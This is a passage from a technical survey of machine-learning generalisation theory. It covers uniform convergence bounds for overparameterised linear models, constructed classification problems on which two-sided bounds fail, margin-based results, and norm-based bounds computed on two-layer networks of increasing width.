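The effect of width on this bound is easiest to see when the labels are pure noise and all features are junk. The minimum-norm interpolator then has an expected squared norm of s²np/(λ(p − 1 − n)) and the lowest test error of any interpolator. With n = 100, λ = 10 and s² = 1, the main term of the bound compares with the test error as follows.

| Features p | Squared norm | Main term of the bound | Test error |
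|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 20.1 | 2.010 | 2.000 |
| 1,101 | 11.0 | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| 10,101 | 10.1 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| Wide limit | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The main term has the right direction, rate and value here. But there is nothing to learn, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so the match concerns only the error added by fitting noise.

When there is a signal, the bound can also show that the model has learned something. In the earlier example of an infinitely wide model with n = 10,000, λ = 100, ten signal features and r² = s² = 1, the squared norm is about 100.9 and the average squared input length is 110, so the main term of the bound is about 1.11. A sharper version by Koehler and colleagues counts only the variance of the weak directions and gives about 1.01. The test error is about 1.001, compared with 2 for a model that always outputs zero.

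The main term alone is not a guarantee, because the proven bound also includes corrections. For junk features, these are of order n/d_J, 1/√d_J, √(d_S/n) and 1/√n, up to constants and logarithms. The term n/d_J shrinks with width at the same rate as the unavoidable error from fitting noise, and it is larger than 1/√d_J until d_J exceeds n². The last two terms do not shrink with width. The constants are also large, and Koehler and colleagues show that 66 is sufficient. With that value, ten signal features and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem applies only with at least about 120,000 training examples, so it does not cover the case considered here.

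### Bounds that depend on the training error

Few practical models fit their data exactly. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended the result to models with any training error. Up to small corrections, and for all linear models in a class at once,

test error ≤ (√(training error) + Rademacher complexity)².

Theorists call such a guarantee an optimistic rate because it is better for models with smaller training error. For interpolators, it reduces to the bound by Koehler and colleagues. With the improved constants, the case with ten signal features would need about 29,000 training examples instead of 120,000.

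The formula shows why the amount of explicit regularisation can matter little when overfitting is benign. If we add a ridge penalty μ to the wide junk-feature model, with λ + μ much smaller than n, the square root of the training error is about sμ/(λ + μ) and the complexity is about sλ/(λ + μ), which sum to s for every μ. With λ = μ = 100 and s² = 1, the training error is 0.25 and the complexity is 0.5, so the bound is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, the same as without the penalty. *Optimistic Rates* proves more generally that, under the conditions for benign overfitting, test error is nearly flat once the norm of the fitted weights exceeds that of the true weights. In simulations with 600 examples and 20 features per example, the bound stayed close to the test error over the whole range of penalties.

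Zhou and colleagues also compared bounds with test error in isotropic regression, using 4,096 examples and varying the number of features. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the simple norm-based bound is the squared norm times g, the number of features per example, which comes to about

r² + s²g/(g − 1).

The bound never falls below r² + s², the error of a model that always outputs zero, and it keeps falling as the model gets wider, even where the test error rises.

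A sharper bound, derived from the same main theorem, corrects this by measuring the complexity of only those models in the ball that lie at a given distance from the true weights. For an interpolator of known norm, it gives upper and lower limits on the test error, which meet at the minimum-norm solution. A companion result covers ordinary least squares below the threshold. Together, the two results reproduce the limiting test error on both sides of the double descent peak, including the range where error rises with width. Uniform convergence can therefore match the direction, rate and value of test error even where the norm alone is misleading. However, this bound requires r² and s², which someone with only training data would have to estimate.

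The corrections for isotropic data are of order n^(−1/4). Zhou and colleagues suspect that no analysis based only on the typical size of the norm can do better, and they proved the corresponding statement about training error for ordinary least squares. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1. With noise variance 1, the unavoidable extra test error from interpolation falls to 0.1 at 11 features per example, so beyond that width the corrections can be as large as the remaining benefit of adding features.

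### Beyond linear models and Gaussian inputs

*Optimistic Rates* assumes the true relation is linear. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) drops this assumption but keeps the Gaussian one. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) extends the bounds to every loss whose square root changes at a limited rate. Its theorem covers a two-layer network whose N hidden units all apply the same weight vector to the input and differ only in their thresholds and output weights. The main complexity term is the norm of that vector times the largest partial sum of the output weights, taken in order of the thresholds, so it need not grow with N. But a correction of order √(N/n), up to logarithms, does grow with N. The guarantee therefore needs many more examples than hidden units, although the network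 can still have more parameters than examples because each input may have many features.

The Gaussian formula can fail when the inputs are not Gaussian. Zhou, Dai and colleagues constructed inputs whose junk features are uncorrelated with the first signal feature x₁ but have a size proportional to 1 + |x₁|, and set the label to (1 + |x₁|)². For these inputs, the formula would limit the interpolator's test error to about 12.9, but no linear model can achieve less than about 19.6. A corrected bound exists, but it gives less weight to examples with large junk features and no longer limits the ordinary squared error.

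Results for other norms also depend on the distribution of the features. Koehler and colleagues proved that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can be consistent for Gaussian inputs if the number of junk features grows faster than exponentially in n. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) shows that this result fails for features that take only two values, plus and minus a constant, where the excess error can grow at least as fast as s² log n. It also proves benign overfitting for the ordinary norm and many others, for a broad family of independent, non-Gaussian features. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) proves related results for norms whose unit balls are sufficiently curved. Barzilai and Shamir analyse the minimum-norm interpolator directly, so their theorem does not bound the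 error of other interpolators in the ball.

### Bounds computed from the fitted model alone

The positive results use facts about the input distribution, such as its total variance. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, asked whether a bound could do without such facts. Their theorem covers every bound that meets the following conditions, however one derives it:

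- It limits the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator, not its generalisation gap.
- Its value depends only on the fitted model, the number of examples n and the confidence level.
- It is valid for all distributions whose inputs and labels have tails no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian.
- It does not worsen by more than a constant factor when the number of examples increases by up to a factor of two.

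For any such bound, there is a sequence of well-behaved distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the true excess error is at most of order 1/√n with high probability. But for most values of n, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two situations whose fitted models have the same distribution. In the harmless one, every input is a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution with one strong direction and about n² weak ones. In the harmful one, 2n inputs are drawn first, and both training and test inputs are then sampled from that list. About 1.39n draws from the list contain about n distinct inputs. When an input repeats, the minimum-norm solution depends only on the average of its labels, so Bartlett and Long can choose the label noise in the harmless case to make the two distributions of fitted models match.

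But the test errors are very different. In the harmful case, about a third of test inputs appear once in the training set. The model has memorised a noisy label for each of them, so its squared error there is twice the noise variance. In the harmless case, test inputs never coincide with training inputs. A bound computed only from the fitted model and n is essentially the same in both cases. It has to be large in the harmful case to be valid, so it is far too large in the harmless one. The condition about sample size is necessary because the two training sets contain different numbers of examples.

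Anyone who inspected the training inputs would notice the repeats, so the theorem does not rule out bounds that use the training data. It also does not contradict the bounds for interpolators. Koehler and colleagues point out that their guarantee limits the generalisation gap and uses the fact that training error is zero, whereas the bounds in the theorem limit excess error and cannot use training error. Their bound also applies only to Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite list. The theorem does not concern changes in width, so a bound that is too large by a constant could still fall with width at the right rate.

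A later result does cover bounds that use the training data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied classification without label noise and considered any estimate of test error computed from the training set, the fitted model and the class of models. If the class can label some set of at least 2n inputs in every possible way, as a sufficiently large network can, every such estimate is wrong by about 1/8 or more for a large share of the combinations of learning algorithm and distribution. They conclude that a bound for overparameterised models can be tight only if it makes suitable assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm.

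## Classification problems built so that two-sided bounds fail

Even a bound that uses full knowledge of the data distribution and the training algorithm can be almost vacuous if it limits the difference between training and test error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for classification problems in which gradient descent reaches a very low test error. In the simplest problem, test error falls exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, while the bound stays close to 1. Later papers disagree about how much this matters for guarantees on test error, which need a bound in only one direction.

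### The smallest class a bound could use

The smallest class of models in the earlier regression argument comes from Nagarajan and Kolter. They used it to define the tightest bound that two-sided uniform convergence could give for one algorithm on one distribution:

1. Choose a collection of training sets of size n that together have probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Train on every set in the collection. The class consists of the resulting models and no others.
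3. Pair every model in the class with every training set in the collection, and find the largest absolute difference between the model's test error and its error on that training set.
4. Choose the collection that makes this largest difference as small as possible.

Nobody could compute this bound in practice, because it requires training on almost every possible training set. It is still useful because no valid two-sided bound for the algorithm can be lower. Any smaller class would leave out models that the algorithm may well produce.

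The bound fails because step 3 pairs each model with training sets other than its own. Suppose every model has a bad training set, on which it misclassifies every example. Step 1 can leave out a share δ of training sets, but it must leave out the same ones for every model. If each model has a different bad set, and the bad sets are as likely as ordinary ones, most of the bad sets stay in the collection.

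### A width sweep in the linear example

In the linear example, each input has a signal part with a few dimensions and a noise part with D dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is never wrong. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each dimension, so its squared length is about 32 whatever D is. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes a gradient step of size 1 for each training example to increase y times the classifier's score. It then predicts the sign of the score. After training, its signal weights are 2nu, and its noise weights are the sum of yᵢ times the noise part of xᵢ over all training examples.

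Multiply each score by the true label, so that a positive number means a correct prediction. The score then depends on the kind of input:

- **Any input.** The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4.
- **A fresh input.** The noise weights have a squared length of about 32n and are independent of the new noise. Their product has mean zero and variance 32n · 32/D = 1,024n/D. The score is therefore 4, plus or minus a standard deviation of 32√(n/D).
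- **A training input.** Its own noise is one of the terms in the noise weights, and contributes its squared length of 32. The score is about 36, with the same standard deviation as before.
- **A training input with its noise part negated.** Its own term now contributes −32, so the score is about −28.

The classifier gets a new input wrong if the noise outweighs the signal, which happens when a normal variable falls more than √(D/n)/8 standard deviations below its mean.

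| Noise dimensions D | Standard deviation of the noise | Test error | Two-sided bound is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64n | 4 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 256n | 2 | 2.3% | 0.977 |
| 1,024n | 1 | 0.003% | 0.99997 |

The last column is computed on the training set with the noise part of every example negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this negated set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. At D = 64n, a score of −28 is seven standard deviations below zero. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the classifier gets even one of the negated examples right is about one in a billion.

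For δ below 1/4, some training set must meet four conditions. It is in the collection, its twin is in the collection, the model it produces has a low test error, and that model gets the whole twin wrong. Each condition fails with probability at most δ, so all four hold together with positive probability. In Step 3, the difference between this model's error on the twin and its test error is then 1 minus the test error. The bound must be at least this large, and this difference grows as the test error falls, so the bound cannot fall with the test error.

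Test error shrinks roughly as exp(−D/(128n)), much faster than the 1/width rate of random-feature regression. This exponential decay is consistent with the Taylor argument for the 1/width rate, because every coefficient in the error's expansion in powers of 1/D is zero.

The sweep also differs from widening a network on fixed data because each added feature is a new noisy input. The total noise variance stays the same, as in the regression model with junk features. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof uses loose inequalities and requires D to be at least about 1,152n · ln(6n/δ), which is roughly 12,700n for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1. The widths in the table are smaller, so its entries come from the direct calculation instead.

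At a fixed D, more training data raises the test error in this problem, because every training example adds noise to the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to a simplification in which the classifier learns the signal direction exactly. If it had to estimate a boundary in K signal dimensions, it would have an additional error of order √(K/n), which falls as n grows and dominates when D is large enough.

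### Other kinds of bound in the same example

A norm-based bound hardly changes with width in this example. The signal weights have length 2√n and the noise weights √(32n), so the whole weight vector has length B = 6√n at every D. The inputs have length X ≈ 5.7, and the margin approaches 36 as D grows. Dividing BX/√n by the margin then gives about 0.94, which symmetrisation doubles to 1.9. In random-feature regression the bound fell with width because the norm did, but here the norm stays constant while the test error falls.

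Giving each model its own bound, for example one proportional to its weight norm, does not avoid the problem, because for most training sets that bound must still cover the negated twin. A margin-based loss does not help either, because for any margin the resulting guarantee is at least one half on more than a share δ of training sets.

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of models drawn at random, usually from near the trained one. Researchers normally state these bounds in one-sided form, but derive them from an inequality that is tight only if average training error and average test error are close, whichever is larger. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, in the linear example, one standard way of adapting such a bound to a single model gives an error bound of at least about 0.22 when the true error is close to zero. This is less severe than a bound near 1, but it still cannot show that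 the error goes to zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found the failure in an infinite-width random-feature model with exponential activations. Each input has D signal dimensions and D noise dimensions, and the signal's squared length is D/4. After one gradient step for each example, the score at a point z is the sum of yᵢ exp(‖(z + xᵢ)/2‖²) over the training examples. At a new point, each training example from the same class contributes about exp(0.75D) and each one from the other class about exp(0.5D), so the model classifies the point correctly.

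Each example in the bad training set has the same noise as an original example but the opposite signal and label. The original example then contributes about exp(D) towards the wrong answer, which outweighs all the others if n is much smaller than exp(D/4). The input dimension therefore only has to grow as the logarithm of n for the failure to occur, even at infinite width.

In the finite linear example, setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with few parameters, low test error and a good bound. That bound would not explain why the original classifier works. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks resemble the original classifier. In their view, stochastic gradient descent finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations that depend on the training set. These fluctuations rarely change how a new input is classified, but they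 can make a two-sided bound fail.

### Why one-sided bounds escape

The model that makes the two-sided bound fail does well on fresh data and badly on a training set, as in the regression argument with reversed junk features. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the approach "not meaningful for one-sided bounds".

Their reasoning applies directly to the linear example. If the collection excludes the few training sets that produce a model with unusually high test error, every model in the class has a test error of about 0.003 per cent at D = 1,024n, so the largest one-sided gap is no more than that. This bound has the right direction, rate and value. But as in regression, choosing the collection requires already knowing which training sets lead to low test error.

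Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the limitation but reply that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions, and Zhou and colleagues agree on this point. Symmetrisation treats the two samples alike, so a small Rademacher complexity limits the gap in either direction. A class with a large two-sided gap therefore cannot have a small Rademacher complexity. This makes the result a serious objection to the usual methods of proof, but not to one-sided uniform convergence. The abstract of Nagarajan's thesis refers to "*any* uniform convergence bound", which claims more than the theorem proves.

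### Bounding a surrogate instead

Uniform convergence can also be useful for a model other than the trained one. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model f̂ with a surrogate Q and split the average generalisation gap into three parts:

gap of f̂ = (test error of f̂ − test error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of f̂).

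Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. The surrogate can fit the training data worse than f̂, as long as it belongs to a class with a small two-sided gap.

One general way to construct the random model Q is to discard some of the training data, draw new data to replace it, and train again. Q then has the same test error as f̂ on average, so the first difference averages to zero.

Negrea and colleagues tried this on a problem modelled on those of Nagarajan and Kolter. The inputs are random strings of 2d bits, and the label states whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner misclassifies only the opposites of its training inputs, formed by flipping every bit, and it gets those right too if they are in the training set. Its test error is at most n/2²ᵈ, yet the two-sided bound over its possible outputs is close to 1. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training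 input. For 1,000 examples with half of the bits discarded, their theorem limits the test error to about 20 per cent for strings of 30 bits, 0.7 per cent for 40 bits and 0.02 per cent for 50 bits.

The bound therefore falls with dimension, as it should, although the true error falls faster, roughly as the square of the bound. However, the bound also falls as the surrogate retains less of the training data, and it is lowest when the surrogate retains none. The class then has a single member, and nearly all of the bound comes from calculating the learner's average error. Negrea and colleagues warn that this extreme is a tautology. A useful surrogate has to retain enough of the data for uniform convergence to account for part of the bound.

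In the linear example, the obvious surrogate is the original classifier without its noise weights. This surrogate makes no errors on training or test data, so the second and third parts of the split are zero and the first part equals the original classifier's test error. The fall in that error from 16 per cent to 0.003 per cent is therefore entirely in the first part, a comparison between the two classifiers that uniform convergence does not cover.

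Linear regression with noisy labels is similar. Negrea and colleagues use the minimum-norm solution for the noiseless labels as the surrogate, and their bound on its gap does not depend on the number of junk features. The term that falls with width measures how much the fitted noise adds to test error, and Bartlett and colleagues calculated it directly. Uniform convergence can therefore hold for a surrogate without explaining why width helps.

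### Two concentric spheres

The linear example has noise dimensions by design and a learner that takes a single pass through the data. To test a more ordinary network, Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two concentric spheres, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent until it classified 99 per cent of the training data with a margin of at least 10. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples.

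Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. Each training point was then moved straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and given that sphere's label. Since the points are uniform on both spheres, the projected training set is as likely to be drawn as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even at the largest sample size, although nothing in the training encouraged this. In plots, the decision boundary bends around each training point and past that point's projection, whereas around fresh points it usually lies between the spheres. The four-condition argument then gives a two-sided bound near 1 again.

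This result is an observation from trained networks of a single width, not a theorem. Nagarajan and Kolter report that complete misclassification requires a sufficiently large width or input dimension, and that more parameters improve test error. Test error would then again fall as the two-sided bound rises, but they don't report results across a range of widths to show how quickly.

The failure also depends on the radii. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the projected set perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter respond informally that in practice a bound has to hold without exact knowledge of the distribution, so it must also cover other pairs of spheres, including some close enough together to fit inside the small bends of the learned boundary.

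*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traces the effect to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final score. The paper studies infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared loss, in which the output bias has initial variance β² and all other biases are zero. Without the output bias, doubling the length of an input doubles the score. The scores of a point and its projection onto the other sphere then always have the same sign, so a correctly classified training point has a misclassified projection. Such a network cannot separate the spheres on fresh data either.

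With a bias, moving a point from radius r to radius r′ changes the score to

f(projection) = (r′/r) f(x) + β²γ(1 − r′/r),

where γ depends on the kernel and the training set but not on x. A network that fits the training data has f(x) = 1 on the inner sphere, of radius r₁, and −1 on the outer sphere, of radius r₂. Substituting these values gives two thresholds. Projections onto the inner sphere become correct when β²γ exceeds r₁/(r₂ − r₁), and projections onto the outer sphere when it exceeds r₂/(r₂ − r₁). With equal classes, accuracy on the projected set therefore jumps from 0 to one half and then to 1. In experiments with 100-dimensional spheres, Bachmann and colleagues found the jumps where the formula puts them.

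For radii of 1 and 1.1 the thresholds are 10 and 11, and for radii of 1 and 2 they are only 1 and 2. This fits the earlier observation that the failure disappears when the spheres are far apart. In an approximate calculation by Bachmann and colleagues, β²γ approaches (r₁ + r₂)/(r₂ − r₁) as the sample grows. For the closer pair this limit is 21, which is above both thresholds, so enough data removes the effect.

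A larger bias removes it without more data. The larger bias also worked in a finite network with two hidden layers and a width of 1,000, trained by gradient descent. Splitting the function into a clean part and a noisy part, along the lines of Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture, did not help. The most important component of the kernel solution classified training and test data perfectly, but still misclassified the projected set when the sample was small.

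Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from data in which only the distance from the centre matters, and that it does not apply directly to other datasets. This makes the spheres weaker evidence about practical networks. But their remedy only makes the network classify one particular bad set correctly. Other bad sets may exist, so this does not prove that the two-sided bound is then small. The remedy also does not address the linear example. On the spheres, the failure with a small bias persists even at infinite width.

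### Near-maximum margins

If uniform convergence cannot explain low test error in these problems, another property of the trained model must. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) use the ratio of the model's margin to the largest margin achievable by any classifier of the same norm. Gradient descent on a linear classifier with separable data tends towards this maximum.

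Their linear problem has a signal of length 1 and noise spread evenly over D other directions. Let κ be n, the number of examples, divided by the squared length of the noise. When Nagarajan and Kolter's example is rescaled to have a signal of length 1, its noise has squared length 8n, so κ = 1/8. Adding noise dimensions while keeping the total length of the noise fixed leaves κ unchanged.

The maximum-margin classifier combines a classifier that uses only the signal and generalises perfectly with one that uses only the noise and memorises the training set. For D much larger than n, the best mixture gives the signal √κ times the weight of the noise. On training points, the signal then contributes κ times as much to the score as the noise does, which for κ = 1/8 gives the 4 and 32 of the earlier calculation. On a fresh input, the signal contribution stays the same, but the noise contribution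 is only about √(n/D) times as large and has a random sign. The classifier can therefore get most of its training margin from memorisation and still predict well.

By the same calculation, a classifier that puts no weight on the signal can reach a fraction 1/√(1 + κ) of the maximum margin, which is 94.3 per cent for κ = 1/8. Any classifier with a larger margin must use the signal in the right direction, and with enough noise dimensions it then has a low test error. As κ shrinks, this threshold approaches 100 per cent of the maximum.

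Glasgow and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large D/n, every near-maximum-margin classifier in this problem has a test error of at most

exp(−κ²D/(36n)) + exp(−n/8),

which is their formula rewritten in terms of κ. For κ = 1/8 the first term is exp(−D/(2,304n)). It falls exponentially with D, like the true error, but 18 times more slowly in the exponent. At D = 1,024n it is still 0.64, against a true error of 0.003 per cent. The direction is right, but the value is useful only for much larger D.

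### A failure of one-sided bounds

Glasgow and colleagues also extend the negative result to one-sided bounds. They reverse the signal of every example in a training set, keeping the noise and the labels. This gives a typical training set from an opposite distribution, in which the signal points the other way. A classifier trained on it learns the signal with the wrong sign.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, that classifier scores −4 + 32 = 28 on the original training set, so it makes no training errors. On fresh data from the original distribution, the noise mostly cancels and the score is about −4, so at D = 256n the classifier is wrong 97.7 per cent of the time. Its test error exceeds its training error by almost 1, and a one-sided bound has to limit this excess. The construction works whenever memorised noise outweighs the signal on the training set, that is, when κ is below 1.

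The reversed classifier has to belong to the class, and Glasgow and colleagues make a stronger assumption about this than Nagarajan and Kolter did. They require one class, fixed in advance, to contain the trained model with probability at least 3/4 under each distribution in a family, which can consist of just two opposite distributions. If the class has to contain the trained model under only a single known distribution, their technique rules out two-sided bounds but not one-sided ones.

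A one-sided bound could therefore still avoid this failure in principle, but only if one knows the signal's direction in advance. In this problem, anyone who knows that direction already knows the best classifier and does not need a bound.

Restricting the class to models with zero training error, which made the bound work in regression, does not help here because the reversed classifier fits every training label. It also has a large margin, 28 compared with a maximum of about 36 at the same norm. This is a problem for classical margin bounds, which limit the gap by a constant divided by a power of the margin. Such a bound must be almost 1 for the reversed classifier, so at the maximum margin it can be no lower than about 28/36 ≈ 0.78 if it is inversely proportional to the margin, or about 0.60 if it is inversely proportional to the margin's square. Glasgow and colleagues prove more generally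 that, for any integer power, the bound stays above a constant while the true error can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Their positive result resembles the regression bound over low-norm interpolators, although they do not describe it as uniform convergence. A classifier with nearly the maximum margin also achieves a given margin with nearly the smallest norm, so both guarantees cover every model that fits the training data with little excess norm. In regression, exceeding the minimum norm by any constant factor raises the error by a limited amount, whereas in this classification problem about 6 per cent of excess norm is enough to remove all the signal.

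Glasgow and colleagues prove similar results for a two-layer network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The signal is one of four points, ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, in two perpendicular directions, and the label is +1 at ±μ₁ and −1 at ±μ₂, as in the logical operation XOR. The output weights are fixed, and each hidden unit applies max(z, 0) raised to a power a between 1 and 2. Their condition for the lower threshold simplifies to κ = 2^(1 + 2/a) − 4, and the upper threshold is κ = 4. For a = 1.5 there are three regimes:

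- If κ is below about 1.04, some near-maximum-margin networks are no better than chance.
- If κ is between about 1.04 and 4, all near-maximum-margin networks generalise when D is large enough, but one-sided uniform convergence bounds are nearly vacuous and polynomial margin bounds cannot fall below a constant.
- If κ is above 4, near-maximum-margin networks still generalise, and the argument against uniform convergence no longer applies.

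A penalty on the weights would not restore uniform convergence in the middle regime, a possibility Nagarajan and Kolter left open. A weak penalty leads to the maximum-margin solution, which contains the memorised noise. The noise component achieves the same margin with a smaller norm than the signal component, so favouring small weights does not remove the noise.

For an ordinary ReLU network, a = 1 and the two thresholds coincide at 4, so the middle regime disappears. The guarantee also does not depend on the number of hidden units, so it is the same for narrow and wide networks and improves only with more input dimensions. Glasgow and colleagues point out that gradient descent may not find a near-maximum-margin solution in a nonlinear network, and they leave open whether the solutions it finds behave the same way.

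## Bounds computed on trained networks of increasing width

The constructed problems show that uniform convergence can fail, but not how published bounds behave on ordinary networks. To test this, several groups have trained two-layer networks of many widths on images and computed the bounds from the resulting weights. Most norm-based bounds rise with width while test error falls. A bound based on how far the hidden weights are from their starting values falls with width, but it was far above 1 in a 2018 experiment. A bound from 2026 stays below 1 even for networks with over 200 million parameters, but it barely changes with width.

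### Norms that keep width out of the formula

Let U be the matrix of a two-layer network's hidden weights, with one row for each of the h hidden units, and let V be its output weights. Two common measures of the size of U are the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which U can stretch an input, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Frobenius norm can be up to √h times as large as the spectral norm.

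Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, asked which of these norms a bound has to limit if it is not to depend on width. Suppose the network has one output, the output weights have length at most b, the spectral norm of U is at most B, and inputs have length at most X. With ReLU units and enough input dimensions, some set of about

(bBX)²h/ε²

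points exists on which this class can produce every pattern of labels with margin ε. In the worst case, a learner needs at least about as many examples as there are points in such a set. The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to width, and limiting the spectral norm alone is not enough.

This would not happen if the units were linear, because the network would then compute a linear function of norm at most bB, whatever its width. The dependence on width comes from the kink in the ReLU. For example, an h × h matrix whose entries are randomly 1/√h or −1/√h has a spectral norm of about 2 when h is large. The absolute value function also has a kink at zero, and applying it to every entry raises the spectral norm to √h, which is 100 for h = 10,000.

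If B limits the Frobenius norm instead, about (bBX/ε)² examples are enough at any width, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on a property of ReLU-like units, but Vardi and colleagues need only an activation that is zero at zero and has a bounded slope.

Vardi and colleagues also found two exceptions in which the spectral norm is enough. One is a very smooth activation, such as a suitably rounded ReLU, although the required number of examples can then grow exponentially with (BX)². The other is a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to many patches of an image. If the output layer is linear, the bound depends on the largest number of patches that share a pixel instead of on the width. If the network outputs the maximum over patches, a factor of log h remains, and they prove that no bound for that class can avoid it.

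The negative result for the spectral norm requires many input dimensions. For Frobenius norms and a fixed number of dimensions, such as the pixels of an image, the known lower and upper limits on the number of examples differ, and nobody has yet shown which is closer to the true number.

A bound can grow with width even if h does not appear in its formula, because the norm of the random starting weights grows as √h. Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice, usually gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. For a network with one output, the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms before training is then about 2√h, which is 16 at 64 hidden units and 1,024 at 262,144.

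### The largest margin available to a wider network

One theoretical result guarantees that a bound never rises with width. The normalised margin is the smallest margin on any training example after rescaling all the weights to a total length of 1. The first version of *On the Margin Theory of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that the largest normalised margin a two-layer network can achieve never falls as the hidden layer widens, and that it stops rising once there are as many hidden units as training examples. A later version extends the first result to networks of any depth.

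The proof resembles Belkin's argument about the smallest norm among interpolators. A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting the additional weights to zero, which changes neither the outputs nor the norm of the weights. The largest margin achievable at a given norm therefore cannot shrink as width grows. For a given depth, the test-error bound is proportional to 1/(margin × √n), apart from smaller terms, so it cannot rise.

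The guarantee applies only if training finds the global minimum of a loss with an explicit penalty on the weights, and only in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. Wei and colleagues have a weaker result for approximate minima. With a suitably small penalty on the squared weights, a two-layer network whose penalised loss is at most twice the minimum has at least an eighth of the largest margin. The bound for that network may then be up to eight times as high as it would be at the largest margin, and this increase could easily exceed the whole benefit of extra width.

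The result also cannot explain improvement in very wide networks, because the two-layer bound does not change once the width h exceeds the number of examples n. In experiments by Bahri and colleagues on networks with one more hidden layer, the gap between test loss and its limit was still shrinking in proportion to 1/h when h was about a hundred times n.

In a simulation, Wei and colleagues used 200 examples labelled by a network with ten hidden units. They trained a second network on these examples from large random weights, once with a weak penalty and once without. The penalised network had a larger normalised margin and better test accuracy, but it had moved further from its initialisation. Ranking the two networks by distance from initialisation would therefore have put them in the wrong order. The starting weights were too large, so moving away from them helped.

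### Six bounds on networks of up to 32,768 units

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro observed in 2015 that test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 falls as hidden units are added, and a 2017 paper showed that existing complexity measures increase with network size. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, doubling the width of the hidden layer from 8 units up to 32,768. They used no weight penalty or other explicit regularisation, and stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to fit the training set, but test error kept falling well beyond that width.

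They then computed six bounds from the trained weights, including all constants and logarithms, for widths from 64 upwards. The table gives the main term of each bound, leaving out the margin, the size of the inputs and a common factor of 1/√n. U₀ and V₀ are the starting weights, d is the number of inputs, and the subscripts F and 2 stand for the Frobenius and spectral norms.

| Complexity measure | Main term | Source of growth with width |
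|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | √(dh) | The number of weights |
| Absolute weights | Largest sum of absolute weights into a unit, multiplied across the two layers | Each output sums over all h hidden units |
| Frobenius norms | ‖U‖F · ‖V‖F | The random starting weights in U |
| Spectral norms and summed distances | ‖U‖₂ · S(V − V₀) + S(U − U₀) · ‖V‖₂ | S adds up the distances that individual units have moved |
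| Spectral norms and total distance | ‖U‖₂ · ‖V − V₀‖F + √h · ‖U − U₀‖F · ‖V‖₂ | The explicit factor √h |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | ‖U₀‖₂ · ‖V‖F + ‖U − U₀‖F · ‖V‖F + √h | The last term, which is small beside the others here |

The sum of the distances that individual hidden units move can be much larger than the total (Frobenius) distance. If 10,000 units each move by 0.01, the Frobenius distance is 1, but the sum is 100. The two are similar only when a few units account for nearly all the movement, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that trained hidden layers are usually dense.

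Only the last bound fell over the whole range of widths, up to networks with about 100 million parameters. The other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose considerably.

Measuring the layers separately shows why. In the hidden layer, the spectral and Frobenius norms first fell and then rose as width increased, but the distance from initialisation fell. A hidden unit's trained weights were almost perpendicular to its starting weights in narrow networks, but pointed in almost the same direction in the widest ones. In the output layer, the norm and the distance from initialisation were close to each other and both decreased with width, so subtracting the starting values matters mostly for the hidden layer.

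### Why a sum over hidden units can shrink

Earlier proofs mostly limited how much each layer as a whole can stretch its input. Neyshabur and colleagues worked with individual hidden units:

1. The output is a sum over hidden units. Unit j contributes vⱼ · max(⟨uⱼ, x⟩, 0), where uⱼ holds its incoming weights and vⱼ its outgoing ones.
2. Let αⱼ limit the length of vⱼ, and let βⱼ limit the distance of uⱼ from its starting value.
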